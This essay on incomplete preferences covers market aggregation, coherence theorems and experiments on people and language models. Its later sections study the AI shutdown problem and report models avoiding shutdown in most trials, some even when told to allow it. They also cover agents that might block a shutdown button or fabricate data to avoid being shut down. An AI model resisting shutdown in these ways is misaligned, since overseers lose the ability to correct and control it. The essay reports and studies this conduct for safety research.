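Clara: 0.8 × ln(coffee) + 0.2 × ln(tea)

Tom: 0.2 × ln(coffee) + 0.8 × ln(tea).

Let w be Clara's share of their total wealth. Together they spend a fraction 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w of that wealth on coffee and the rest on tea. There is as much coffee as tea, so the price of a unit of coffee, measured in tea, is

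(0.2 + 0.6w) / (0.8 − 0.6w).

| Clara's share of wealth | Price of coffee in tea | Clara holds | Tom holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.54 | 57 coffee, 8 tea | 43 coffee, 92 tea |
| 1/2 | 1 | 80 coffee, 20 tea | 20 coffee, 80 tea |
| 3/4 | 1.86 | 92 coffee, 43 tea | 8 coffee, 57 tea |

When the two traders have equal wealth, both will want to sell coffee to a stranger who offers 1.5 units of tea per unit. When Clara has three-quarters of the wealth, both would rather buy coffee at that price. The traders together own 100 units of each good in both cases, so no utility function of the totals can explain both responses.

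The distribution of wealth is thus a hidden state, like the traveller's route in the earlier example. Wentworth points out that traders never spontaneously give their wealth to one another. Wealth can still shift between them, for instance when they bet on different outcomes or own different things whose prices change. The market's preferences over the same goods then depend on who became rich.

### How a market differs from a committee with vetoes

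Clara and Tom each refuse any trade that would lower their own utility, so the proof that no series of trades can exploit a committee also applies to them. But traders can rearrange their holdings to make an offer acceptable, whereas committee members under the veto rule can only vote on offers.

Suppose Clara and Tom are equally wealthy and a stranger offers 35 units of tea for 20 of coffee, all or nothing. Tom has only 20 units of coffee and won't give up all of it. If Clara took the offer alone, she would have 60 coffee and 55 tea, and her utility would fall from 4.105 to 4.077. But she can take the offer and then buy 9 units of coffee from Tom for 15 of tea. That leaves her with 69 coffee and 40 tea, and Tom with 11 coffee and 95 tea, which raises each one's utility from 4.105 to more than 4.12.

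Because traders care about their own holdings, the market's totals don't reliably show whether someone has exploited it. Suppose Clara and Tom haven't met, and each has 50 units of each good. A broker could buy 20 units of coffee from Tom for 20 of tea and sell them to Clara for 30 of tea. The market would then have 10 fewer units of tea and the same amount of coffee, yet both traders would be better off. If Clara and Tom had already traded with each other until neither could gain without a loss to the other, no broker could have taken goods out of the market without making at least one of them worse off.

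### When one utility function is enough

In 1953, the economist William Gorman asked under what conditions total demand depends only on prices and total income, and not on how the income is divided. Jackson and Yariv (2018) restate his answer in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*. At given prices, everyone must spend each additional dollar in the same way, though they can differ in how they spend the rest of their money. Clara and Tom don't meet this condition, because moving a dollar from Tom to Clara raises total spending on coffee by 60 cents.

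A weaker requirement is that one utility function should fit the market while the distribution of wealth stays the same. Clara and Tom meet it. Imagine a planner who divides the goods to maximize

w × (Clara's utility) + (1 − w) × (Tom's utility).

For any totals, the best division gives the planner a utility of

(0.2 + 0.6w) × ln(total coffee) + (0.8 − 0.6w) × ln(total tea),

plus a constant. When w is 3/4, the weights on coffee and tea are 0.65 and 0.35, which gives the market's price of 1.86. The planner also divides the goods exactly as Clara and Tom do by trading.

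This method works much more generally. It needs complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every good in every possible event. Under standard assumptions, the outcome of trade is then undominated, so by the weighted-sum theorem it maximizes some weighted sum of the traders' utilities. Ma and Zhang credit a 1960 paper by Takashi Negishi with constructing a representative agent's utility function for such markets. *Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers and without Demand Aggregation* (Constantinides, 1982) used a similar planner to study asset prices over time without Gorman's condition.

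The planner's utility function need not resemble any trader's. Maliar and Maliar (2005) find that it matches Gorman's for some common families of preferences, but in other cases it depends on parameters describing how the traders differ. Leisen (2020) warns that its form may also depend on the length of time under study, so a function that fits prices over one period may not fit their movements over a longer one.

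#### Groups that share risks

Groups that invest together face the same problem. In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, Wilson (1967) found a special case in which a syndicate acts like one individual whose beliefs and attitude to risk combine those of its members. He published a more general theory of syndicates in 1968.

Suppose two partners each value a gain of x dollars at −e^(−x/T), where T is the partner's risk tolerance, $1,000 for the first and $3,000 for the second. They are offered a bet on a fair coin flip that will either win them $5,000 or lose them $2,000. Either partner would refuse this bet alone, but both will accept if the first takes a quarter of the result and the second three-quarters. As a pair, they choose between risks like one person with a risk tolerance of $4,000.

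In *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989) describe all the groups whose choices are this simple, assuming that members dislike risk and agree about probabilities. Each member's risk tolerance must be constant or rise linearly with wealth, with the same slope for everyone. The members then share every risk in fixed proportions, apart from side payments, and can decide which risks to take before they settle who gets what.

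In any other group, the better of two risks can depend on how the members would divide them. Such a group will sometimes accept a gamble between two lotteries even though it would reject each lottery alone. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this a "Horror" but think it may be less unreasonable than it looks. Alice and Bob gained from the stranger's coin flip in the same way, because each deal suited only one of them. A single expected utility maximizer would never accept such a gamble, because for it a gamble between two options can't be better than both.

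#### Traders who learn by getting richer

A market can act like a single maximizer even when its distribution of wealth changes. As Wentworth mentions in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), a market of Kelly bettors, who each maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, is equivalent to one expected utility maximizer that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Suppose two Kelly bettors have $100 each and can bet on whether a card will be red. The first thinks the probability is 80% and the second thinks it is 40%. Each spends that fraction of their money on claims that pay out if the card is red, and the rest on claims that pay out if it isn't. The price of a claim that pays $1 if the card is red is therefore 60 cents, the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities.

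If the card is red, the first bettor ends up with 80/0.6 = $133 and the second with $67. For a second card about which they hold the same beliefs, the price will be

2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.67.

Someone who began by giving each bettor an equal chance of being right would reach the same figure by Bayes' rule. The market still has a hidden state, but here it records what the market has learned. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility results for groups with different beliefs, because the single maximizer only chooses how to bet the group's total money and has no preference about who should get it.

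Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, give a similar example in which two people with logarithmic utility act together like one person with the average of their beliefs. If the second person has a square-root utility function instead, no single utility function and set of beliefs fits the way they share risks. But if someone with square-root utility and the original pair's average beliefs joins that pair, all three act like a single maximizer, although the newcomer and one of the original members could not do so as a pair. This group is a counterexample to a theorem of Wilson's, which claimed that a group with different beliefs acts like an individual only if, in each state of the world, every member's share changes linearly with the group's total payoff.

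### What the negative results rule out

Many economists reject representative agents, but for different reasons. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, starts from theorems that Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s. When we add up the demands of ordinary utility maximizers, the total is guaranteed only to have no jumps, stay within the total budget, and depend only on relative prices. Any pattern with these properties is the total demand of some group of utility maximizers, at least if no price is too close to zero.

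A group can therefore choose one bundle when a second is available, but choose the second when the first is available. This happens if Clara and Tom buy from a large outside market where coffee and tea cost the same and their joint budget buys 200 units in total. They buy 100 coffee and 100 tea when they are equally wealthy, but 130 coffee and 70 tea when Clara has three-quarters of the wealth. They could afford either bundle in both cases.

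The theorems are more troubling than this example, because the reversal can happen without any redistribution. When people own different goods, a change in prices is enough to make some of them richer. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that even people with identical preferences and almost equal incomes can produce any of these patterns.

But the theorems show only that such markets are possible. Kirman also describes work by Werner Hildenbrand and Jean-Michel Grandmont in which enough variety among people makes total demand well behaved. In Grandmont's example, people don't have to maximize anything, as long as they stay within their budgets. If we take his method to its limit, total demand matches that of a single utility maximizer who doesn't represent any particular person.

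A utility function that fits what a market buys can even conflict with the preferences of everyone in the market. Kirman reports an example by Michael Jerison with two people who have fixed shares of total income. Their joint purchases fit a single utility function that ranks one situation above another, yet both people prefer the second. This can't happen with the planner's function for fixed welfare weights if people divide the goods as the planner would, because the planner's utility is then a weighted sum of theirs.

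#### A stricter definition

Jackson and Yariv instead consider a family of utility functions that share a formula but differ in a number, such as one that measures how much a person dislikes risk. They require a representative agent to belong to the same family as the individuals, and its utility from the average allocation to equal the weighted average of their utilities. They prove that this is possible only if everyone's utility is a linear function of what they receive, with the same slopes. Hardly any economic model uses such preferences, because they rule out risk aversion.

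Their condition has to hold for every way of dividing the goods, including wasteful ones. Clara and Tom can't meet it, because their average utility depends on who gets the coffee. A planner's utility function still exists for them because the planner considers only the best division of each total.

When people share a single reward instead of dividing it, a representative agent fails to exist mainly because its utility function is required to belong to the same family as the individuals' functions. Suppose two people have constant relative risk aversion, with coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8, and we average their utilities with equal weights. The average has a coefficient of 0.5 when the reward is 1, but only about 0.24 when it is 100. It is a valid utility function, but its coefficient isn't constant, as each individual's is. Jackson and Yariv acknowledge that a representative agent does exist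 in this case if we allow any concave utility function.

#### The search for a general proof

Thomas Kwa and Ryan Kidd searched the economics literature for a proof of Wentworth's 2019 claim. They hoped to find a theorem about what a market's traders must be like, assuming only that the market's choices are coherent. They found nothing general enough. The closest result, by Jackson and Yariv, rules out only utility functions of a restricted form. A bounty for a better result produced nothing either.

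Kwa was 90% sure that economists use "representative agent" to mean an agent whose preferences resemble those of a typical individual, and that the term doesn't cover whether a market has complete preferences at all. This fits Jackson and Yariv's definition. But economists also use the term without requiring that resemblance. Kirman defines a representative individual as one whose choices coincide with the group's total choices, and the planners of Negishi and Constantinides needn't resemble anyone.

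The theorems of Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu come closer to what Kwa and Kidd wanted, since they imply that for some markets, no utility function over total purchases fits. They don't imply this for any particular market, and they don't rule out a utility function that also depends on the distribution of wealth. The coffee and tea example shows that Wentworth's claim holds for a market's total holdings when wealth can shift freely, but nobody seems to have proved it as generally as he stated it.

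### Whether a missing representative agent means unclaimed profit

In 2023, Wentworth and Lorell argued the reverse in *Why Not Subagents?*, whose alternative title is "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". They challenge economists who say that real markets have no representative agent. If the traders could all gain from a contract that completed the market's preferences, someone could charge them for arranging it, so Wentworth and Lorell ask why those economists haven't become rich by doing so.

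Suppose the weather decides each year, with equal odds, whether Clara or Tom owns three-quarters of the coffee and tea. Without insurance, coffee costs 1.86 units of tea in Clara's good years and 0.54 in Tom's, and no fixed weights fit both prices. If they agree in advance to split everything equally, the price is always 1 and equal weights always fit.

| | Clara's expected utility | Tom's expected utility |
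|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 4.008 | 4.008 |
| Equal split every year | 4.105 | 4.105 |

The difference is worth about 9% of their goods. A broker who arranged the agreement could keep up to 9 units of coffee and 9 of tea a year without leaving either of them worse off. In this case, the lack of a representative agent does correspond to a missed gain, as Wentworth and Lorell claim.

But the challenge conflates different kinds of representative agent. Once Clara and Tom have insurance, no further contract can benefit both of them. They still violate Gorman's condition, because a tax that moved half of Tom's wealth to Clara would raise the price of coffee from 1 to 1.86. Their market therefore has no representative agent in Gorman's sense, yet there is no profit to collect. *Lecture 0*, a set of Oxford lecture slides, notes that redistribution can matter even when complete markets guarantee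 a representative agent. Kirman gives a practical example, a model in which new limits on borrowing to buy shares affect only some investors. The representative agent that fitted the market before the change no longer fits it.

The challenge is stronger where insurance is missing, and there is evidence that it is. Constantinides and Duffie (1996), in *Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers*, show that lasting, uninsurable shocks to people's earnings could explain asset prices that are hard to match with a single-consumer model. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, simulated an economy in which people had limited access to capital markets and couldn't freely adjust how much they worked. A single household's choices could explain the economy's total employment, consumption and wages only if its utility function was unstable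 or not concave. Economists often find the same when they fit a single household to American data.

Some of the missing contracts would not be worth making. Pratt and Zeckhauser give three reasons why groups usually leave their members' other wealth out of an agreement to share risks. The members may disagree about how likely they are to become rich or poor, they may be able to influence their own wealth, and others may be unable to check it. If Clara and Tom worked less because they were insured, and the harvest shrank by 10%, they would be better off without insurance. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that private information can also prevent a broker from arranging worthwhile deals. Much of the inequality in wealth exists before people are old enough to sign a contract, and by then the rich have no reason to insure the poor against having been born poor.

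A market can also miss gains that no broker could collect. According to *The Inefficiency of the Stock Market Equilibrium* (1982), a stock market with more than one good and an incomplete set of markets is generally inefficient, meaning that a planner could help everyone by changing what they trade, using only existing contracts. Individual traders have no reason to make these changes, because each takes prices as given and ignores how their trades affect others through prices. To collect the gain, a broker would have to get a large part of the market to change its trades at once.

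Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the work to be designing and marketing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people. That may be true of some contracts, and people do make money by selling new kinds of insurance and financial assets. But a broker also has to verify losses, keep customers from taking advantage of their cover, and collect from the people who turn out to be lucky. The broker can profit from Clara and Tom only if all this costs less than 9% of what they own.

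## Experiments on preference gaps in people and AI systems

The committees and planners discussed so far have preference gaps by stipulation. Economists have also looked for gaps in real people. These are hard to detect because most experiments make people choose, and someone with a gap will then pick an option just as someone with a preference would.

### Gaps in people's preferences

An experiment can get around this by letting people leave the choice to chance. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) offered participants €15 for drawing a ball of their chosen colour, red or black, from one of two urns. Urn B held 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Participants knew Urn A's mixture, which changed by five balls at a time over 21 questions, from all red to all black. For each question, they could pick Urn A, pick Urn B, or say they were indifferent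 and let a fair random device decide.

The 21 questions work like a series of small bonuses. Someone who thinks Urn B gives them a 50% chance of winning should be indifferent only when Urn A also holds 50 winning balls. They should prefer Urn A if it holds 55 and Urn B if Urn A holds 45. An indifferent person should therefore leave the choice to chance at most once. Someone who does so in several questions still has no preference after Urn A gains five winning balls, as would be expected if they had a preference gap.

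In Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half the participants left the choice to chance more than once. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because hardly anyone did this when a sure payment replaced the unknown urn. But some people may simply like to randomize, so Cettolin and Riedl ran a second experiment to separate that motive from preference gaps. Of the participants who had shown the pattern, about half behaved as if they had gaps, about a third as if they liked randomizing, and the rest fitted both descriptions. The behaviour of roughly a quarter of all participants therefore points specifically to gaps.

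Another method is to charge people a small amount to put off a choice. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, but someone with a preference gap might. But people with complete preferences may also pay if they expect to learn something or change their minds. Cettolin and Riedl raise this problem about an experiment by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer, in which people paid to postpone choices between gambles and sure amounts.

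In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked their 639 main participants to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two equally, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and use those tastes to choose a gamble for them later. It would ignore any comparison they said they couldn't make.

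About 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but they said so in only about 3% of comparisons. Nielsen and Rigotti compare this with the results of other methods.

| What people could do | Share who did it | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a small cost to put off choosing a headset | 35% | Wanting to keep their options open |
| Say they didn't know how they ranked two gambles | 39% | Not bothering to work it out |
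| Randomize over a range of similar choices | 50–75% | Liking to randomize |
| Say they were unsure, but name a switching point anyway | 87% | Mild doubt about a real preference |

Participants in the word-of-the-day experiment seem to have understood the difference between a gap and a tie. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They tended to report ties between gambles with similar payoffs and gaps between gambles with very different ones. They took slightly longer to say they didn't know than to state a preference, about 10.5 seconds compared with 8.8. This suggests they weren't just avoiding effort, though a difference of this size could be due to chance.

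One of Nielsen and Rigotti's checks is less informative because it rules out random answers but doesn't separate preference gaps from ties. If someone can't rank two gambles, they shouldn't prefer the second to an improved version of the first. When participants couldn't rank the original pair but stated a preference after the improvement, they preferred the improved gamble 87% of the time. The figure was 89% when they had considered the original pair equally good.

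When the same participants answered the questions without the option of reporting a gap or a tie, they reversed 14% of the preferences they had stated with that option. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps people aren't aware of, in which case 98% of participants had at least one gap. But occasional mistakes could produce a similar figure, because each participant had about 45 chances to reverse a preference. Someone with complete preferences who chose by mistake 6% of the time would have a 94% chance of at least one reversal.

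The pattern of the reversals is better evidence, because people reversed themselves most often on the comparisons that others most often said they couldn't make. The correlation was about 0.8 for both sets of questions. *Difficult Decisions* describes an experiment that sets limits on how much of people's behaviour even very general kinds of complete preferences could explain. Choices that didn't fit expected utility theory usually fell outside these limits too.

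The experiments give conflicting evidence about where the gaps come from. Cettolin and Riedl's participants almost stopped leaving choices to chance when they knew the odds. This fits Bewley's theory, in which the committee members disagree about probabilities. But when Nielsen and Rigotti told people the probabilities, 37% still reported a gap, almost as many as before, which suggests that the members have different utilities. The results may differ because Cettolin and Riedl's participants knew nothing about what was in the urn, whereas Nielsen and Rigotti's participants, who bet on verbs, had seen a month of past words and could make a reasonable guess.

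### Attachment to the status quo

People are often reluctant to give up what they already have. This might seem to support Wentworth's suggestion that a human mind behaves like a committee with vetoes. Suppose someone won't sell a mug for less than $9 but wouldn't have paid more than $4 for it. A committee would behave this way if one member valued the mug at $4 and another at $9, since both have to agree to any purchase or sale.

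But a single mind that dislikes losses more than it likes gains would do the same. Say the mug is worth $6 to this person, and any loss counts one and a half times as much as an equal gain. They won't sell for less than $9 (1.5 × $6), and they won't pay more than $4, because a $4 loss counts as much as a $6 gain.

To tell these explanations apart, we could offer the person a choice between the mug and cash when they have neither. The loss-averse person would take the mug if the cash was less than $6 and the cash if it was more. The committee would have a preference gap at every amount between $4 and $9, so adding fifty cents to a $6 offer wouldn't close it.

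Nielsen and Rigotti's participants also didn't own either of the gambles they compared. Some still had gaps, so gaps don't depend on owning one of the options. But gaps appeared in only 3% of comparisons. At that rate, a committee would rarely veto a trade, so its vetoes would be a poor explanation for a widespread reluctance to trade. Gaps may matter more when the options are harder to compare. About half of a separate group of participants couldn't rank gambles whose payoffs were complicated formulas containing unknown amounts.

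Cettolin and Riedl note that economists have used incomplete preferences to explain attachment to the status quo. A committee that requires unanimity could therefore explain this attachment, but loss aversion and the trouble of making a trade are simpler explanations. None of these experiments tested the bolder part of Wentworth's suggestion, that the brain contains separate optimizers that negotiate with one another.

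### Language models' stated preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether large language models' answers fit a utility function. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one the model would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked each question several times, in both orders. They recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

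They assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. The further apart they are compared with the spreads, the more consistently it chooses the better one.

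This formula predicted the answers of larger models more accurately. Larger models' answers also formed fewer cycles. If a model answered at random, about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was closer to the average value of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

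Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models chose more decisively, which they interpret as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming more complete. But decisiveness is a poor measure of completeness if the model has to choose. A committee with preference gaps could add up its members' scores whenever it had to answer "A" or "B". Its answers would be decisive and free of cycles, even if it would refuse to trade either outcome for the other.

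The human experiments show that a low rate of cycles is weak evidence that people have no preference gaps. When Nielsen and Rigotti's participants had to choose, only 4% of their choices violated transitivity, although 39% of those participants had reported gaps.

Forced choices can also produce exchange rates between things that a chooser wouldn't willingly trade. Mazeika and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The same model may deny valuing one country's people more than another's if asked outright. Mazeika and colleagues think the calculation reveals a hidden preference, and it may, but a model with a preference gap between lives in the two countries would also produce some exchange rate if it could never decline to answer.

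A better test would add a small bonus to one option, as in the example of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If a model chose the egg and the album equally often, with or without a dollar added to the egg, but always preferred the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, no set of average utilities would fit its answers.

### Why an AI system might need gaps

Thornley proposes deliberately building preference gaps into AI systems. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Designing such an agent is known as the shutdown problem.

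Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a theorem by Thornley about why this is hard. The theorem covers an agent that can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. Under six assumptions, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

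An agent with complete preferences will therefore leave the button alone only if it values the two prospects exactly equally, whereas an agent with a gap between them can leave it alone without an exact tie. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens to the agent until it shuts down. The agent could prefer one hour-long trajectory to another, but would have a gap between any hour-long trajectory and any day-long one. No bonus would be large enough to close this gap, unlike the one between the egg and the album.

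Thornley argues that such an agent wouldn't spend resources to influence when it shuts down. In one of his examples, the agent can use some of its resources to block the shutdown button.

| Action | If it shuts down early | If it shuts down late | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

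An ordinary expected utility maximizer blocks the button because blocking it makes the more valuable late shutdown much more likely. Thornley's agent compares early shutdowns only with other early ones and late shutdowns only with other late ones. Leaving the button alone is better in both cases, so the agent doesn't block it.

The argument depends on the agent giving something up when it resists shutdown, but a reader of Thornley's proposal objected that it may not have to. An agent might have idle moments with nothing better to do than take control of the button. It might also avoid shutdown by making up data for its operators, which could take less effort than collecting real data. Leaving the button alone would then not be the better option at every length.

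There may be other ways to solve the problem. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the results of its actions at the button, not about whether it interfered. Thorstad points out that some natural solutions reject this assumption. He also doubts there is much evidence yet that AI systems would resist shutdown when it matters.

The most thorough study Thorstad discusses is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three leading models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When told to allow shutdown, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 avoided it in only 0% and 2% of trials, but xAI's Grok 4 still did so in 72%. A stronger instruction, that shutdown took priority over everything else, lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%. Thorstad adds that researchers at Google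 DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply. Since the models had been told to finish the problems, much of their resistance may have come from conflicting instructions.

### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley treats an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. His training scheme, DReST ("discounted reward for same-length trajectories"), therefore reduces the agent's reward if it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length.

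In a simplified version, an agent does a task twice and chooses a short or long trajectory each time. It can earn up to 1 point per attempt, but earns 10% less on the second attempt if it chooses the same length again. An agent that does the task perfectly earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 points if it always chooses the long trajectory. If it flips a coin each time instead, it repeats its choice half the time and earns 1.95 points on average.

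An agent that remembered its first choice could do better still by switching every time, for a total of 2 points. It would then follow a fixed pattern instead of choosing at random, so the training hides its earlier choices. The points also have to measure how well the agent did for a trajectory of that length. If long trajectories earned three times as many points as short ones, the agent would do best by always choosing long ones, despite the penalty.

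In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried DReST on simple agents that moved around small grids. They measured how "neutral" each agent was, meaning how randomly it chose between lengths, and how "useful" it was, meaning how effectively it pursued its goal given the length it had chosen. The agents learned to be both neutral and useful.

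In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended this to agents controlled by larger neural networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The agents with larger networks scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents trained with a conventional reward, depending on the learning algorithm. The language models came close to the maximum usefulness score.

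They also gave the language models a kind of choice that hadn't come up in training, in which a model could accept a loss to influence when it shut down. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports the following changes.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

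This result is the most relevant to Thornley's proposal because it bears on whether agents that learn to choose randomly between lengths also become unwilling to pay for a particular length. Training clearly made both models less willing to pay. But the kind of agent Thornley wants would never pay, and Qwen still paid with an average probability of 0.30 after training.

How much this matters depends on how someone runs the model. If it always gives its most likely answer, it will almost never pay, but language models often pick their answers at random according to their probabilities. If Qwen had ten independent opportunities to influence its shutdown and a 30% chance of taking each, it would have a 97% chance of taking at least one.

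A refusal to pay also doesn't prove that the model has a gap. As with the fees for swapping A and B, to show a gap the model would have to refuse in both directions, even after one trajectory had improved by more than twice the cost.

#### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning they make AI systems perform worse. The high usefulness scores are compatible with this, because they measure how well an agent does given the trajectory length it has chosen. Suppose an agent can collect at most one coin in a short trajectory and three in a long one. An ordinary agent always takes the long trajectory and collects three coins. A perfectly neutral and useful agent has the highest possible usefulness score, but it takes each length half the time and so collects two coins on average.

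If users decide how long the agent runs, they lose little from its neutrality, because it works as well as it can for however long they let it run. The lost coin is a real drawback if the agent has to decide for itself when a job is worth continuing.

#### Further training

These experiments measured the agents' choices right after DReST training. They don't show whether the agents would keep choosing this way if developers then trained them for another purpose, as is common with language models.

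They might not, because without the penalty for repeating a length, the coin-flipping agent in the simplified example no longer has an advantage over one that always takes the long trajectory. If the new training also rewards the total number of coins, the second agent does better, and the training will push the first to become like it. Thornley concedes that the first agent may have no reason to resist this change.

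Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower ratings to outcomes in which their preferences would later be reversed. But the researchers asked about reversing a preference the model already had, so their results don't show whether a model would object to gaining a preference where it had none. A more direct test would be to train the DReST models on ordinary tasks and then offer them the same chances to pay to influence their shutdown.

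## What coherence arguments establish about agents

Thornley's shutdown proposal works only if a capable agent keeps its preference gaps, but the coherence argument implies that a capable agent won't have any. Writers on AI safety have made this argument since the 2000s, usually citing theorems in support but often without saying which ones.

### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

Thornley traces the argument to Steve Omohundro's 2007 paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. Omohundro tried to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the assumption that an agent has no vulnerabilities, rather than from their axioms.

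According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness. Omohundro treated preferences without cycles as transitive, and transitive preferences as a full ranking. But an agent can prefer X to Y and Y to Z and not rank X against Z, so its preferences have no cycle but aren't transitive. Transitive preferences can also leave options unranked. The pizza agent's strict preferences are transitive, yet it doesn't rank pepperoni against mushroom. Thornley adds that Omohundro overlooked continuity, and that his treatment of gambles simplified a 1987 argument by Green, who had assumed every axiom except independence.

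Yudkowsky begins *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* by asking why an artificial intelligence would care that expected utility is popular with academics. He answers that agents without consistent values suffer losses, as Alice did when she paid more for oranges than she sold them for. Whether this answer covers preference gaps depends on whether we count refused trades as losses.

Suppose a two-member committee trades fruit only when both members agree. One member thinks an orange is worth 2 apples, and the other thinks it is worth 6. The committee therefore buys oranges only for 2 apples or fewer and sells them only for 6 or more, so it never loses apples by buying an orange and selling it back. Every trade it makes is consistent with valuing an orange at any fixed number of apples from 2 to 6.

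However, no single value for an orange explains all the committee's refusals. If someone offers the committee an orange for 3 apples, and someone else then offers 5 apples for an orange, it refuses both. An orange would have to be worth at most 3 apples to explain the first refusal and at least 5 to explain the second. The committee would have gained 2 apples by accepting both offers. Yudkowsky is therefore right about this committee if we count refusals as choices. But a committee that foresees both offers and compares plans avoids this loss without deciding what an orange is worth. It will accept the two offers together, and it can still refuse either one when it comes alone.

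### The theorems behind the argument

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley reviewed the results that others had cited and concluded that none of them shows that an agent must either be representable as maximizing expected utility or be liable to pursue dominated strategies. The table lists these results, whether each involves losses, and whether each assumes completeness.

| Result | Subject | Involves losses? | Assumes completeness? |
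|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences between lotteries with known probabilities | No | Yes |
| Savage | Preferences between actions with uncertain results | No | Yes |
| Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences between ways the world might be | No | Yes |
| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief | Yes | Not for preferences, but each bet has a single fair price |
| Cox | Degrees of belief | No | Not for preferences, but each belief has a single strength |
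| Complete class theorem | Policies for responding to observations | Yes | Yes |

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey are representation theorems. They specify which preferences a utility function can describe. Savage also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern take them as given. All three theorems assume completeness, so none can show that an agent with incomplete preferences would lose anything.

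Dutch book arguments involve losses. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a card is red, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it isn't. They spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the card is. Their degrees of belief add up to 120%, which breaks the rules of probability. By a similar argument, someone who doesn't update their beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for taking in new evidence, can face a sure loss.

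These arguments restrict an agent's beliefs but not its desires. They also usually assume that the agent has one price for each ticket, at which it will either buy or sell, and a committee like Bewley's has no such price. If one member thinks the card has a 30% chance of being red and another thinks 50%, the committee will pay at most 30 cents for the first ticket and 50 cents for the second. It never spends more than 80 cents on a pair worth $1, although no single probability describes its beliefs.

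The complete class theorem comes closest to the result required for the coherence argument. A policy here specifies what the agent does after each possible observation. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to all the possible circumstances. This is the weighted-sum theorem with circumstances in place of committee members and probabilities in place of weights.

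The theorem assumes a single score for each result. If two committee members score the results differently and there are two possible circumstances, each policy has four scores, and the same mathematics gives each score a weight. The first member might count for more in one circumstance and the second in the other, so the weights need not reduce to a probability for each circumstance and one fixed utility function.

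#### Money pumps for the other axioms

Gustafsson's money pumps are the best attempt to supply what the theorems leave out. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If the argument for completeness fails, an agent with preference gaps can reject the other three arguments too, though someone might still find versions that don't assume completeness.

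Nobody seems to have found a sure loss for agents that violate continuity. Suppose an agent prefers $10 to $9.99, but prefers $9.99 for certain to any gamble between $10 and death. It will pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of death, and would pay the same penny if the chance were a thousand times smaller. The penny removes a risk of death, so paying it isn't a sure loss, though it may look excessive.

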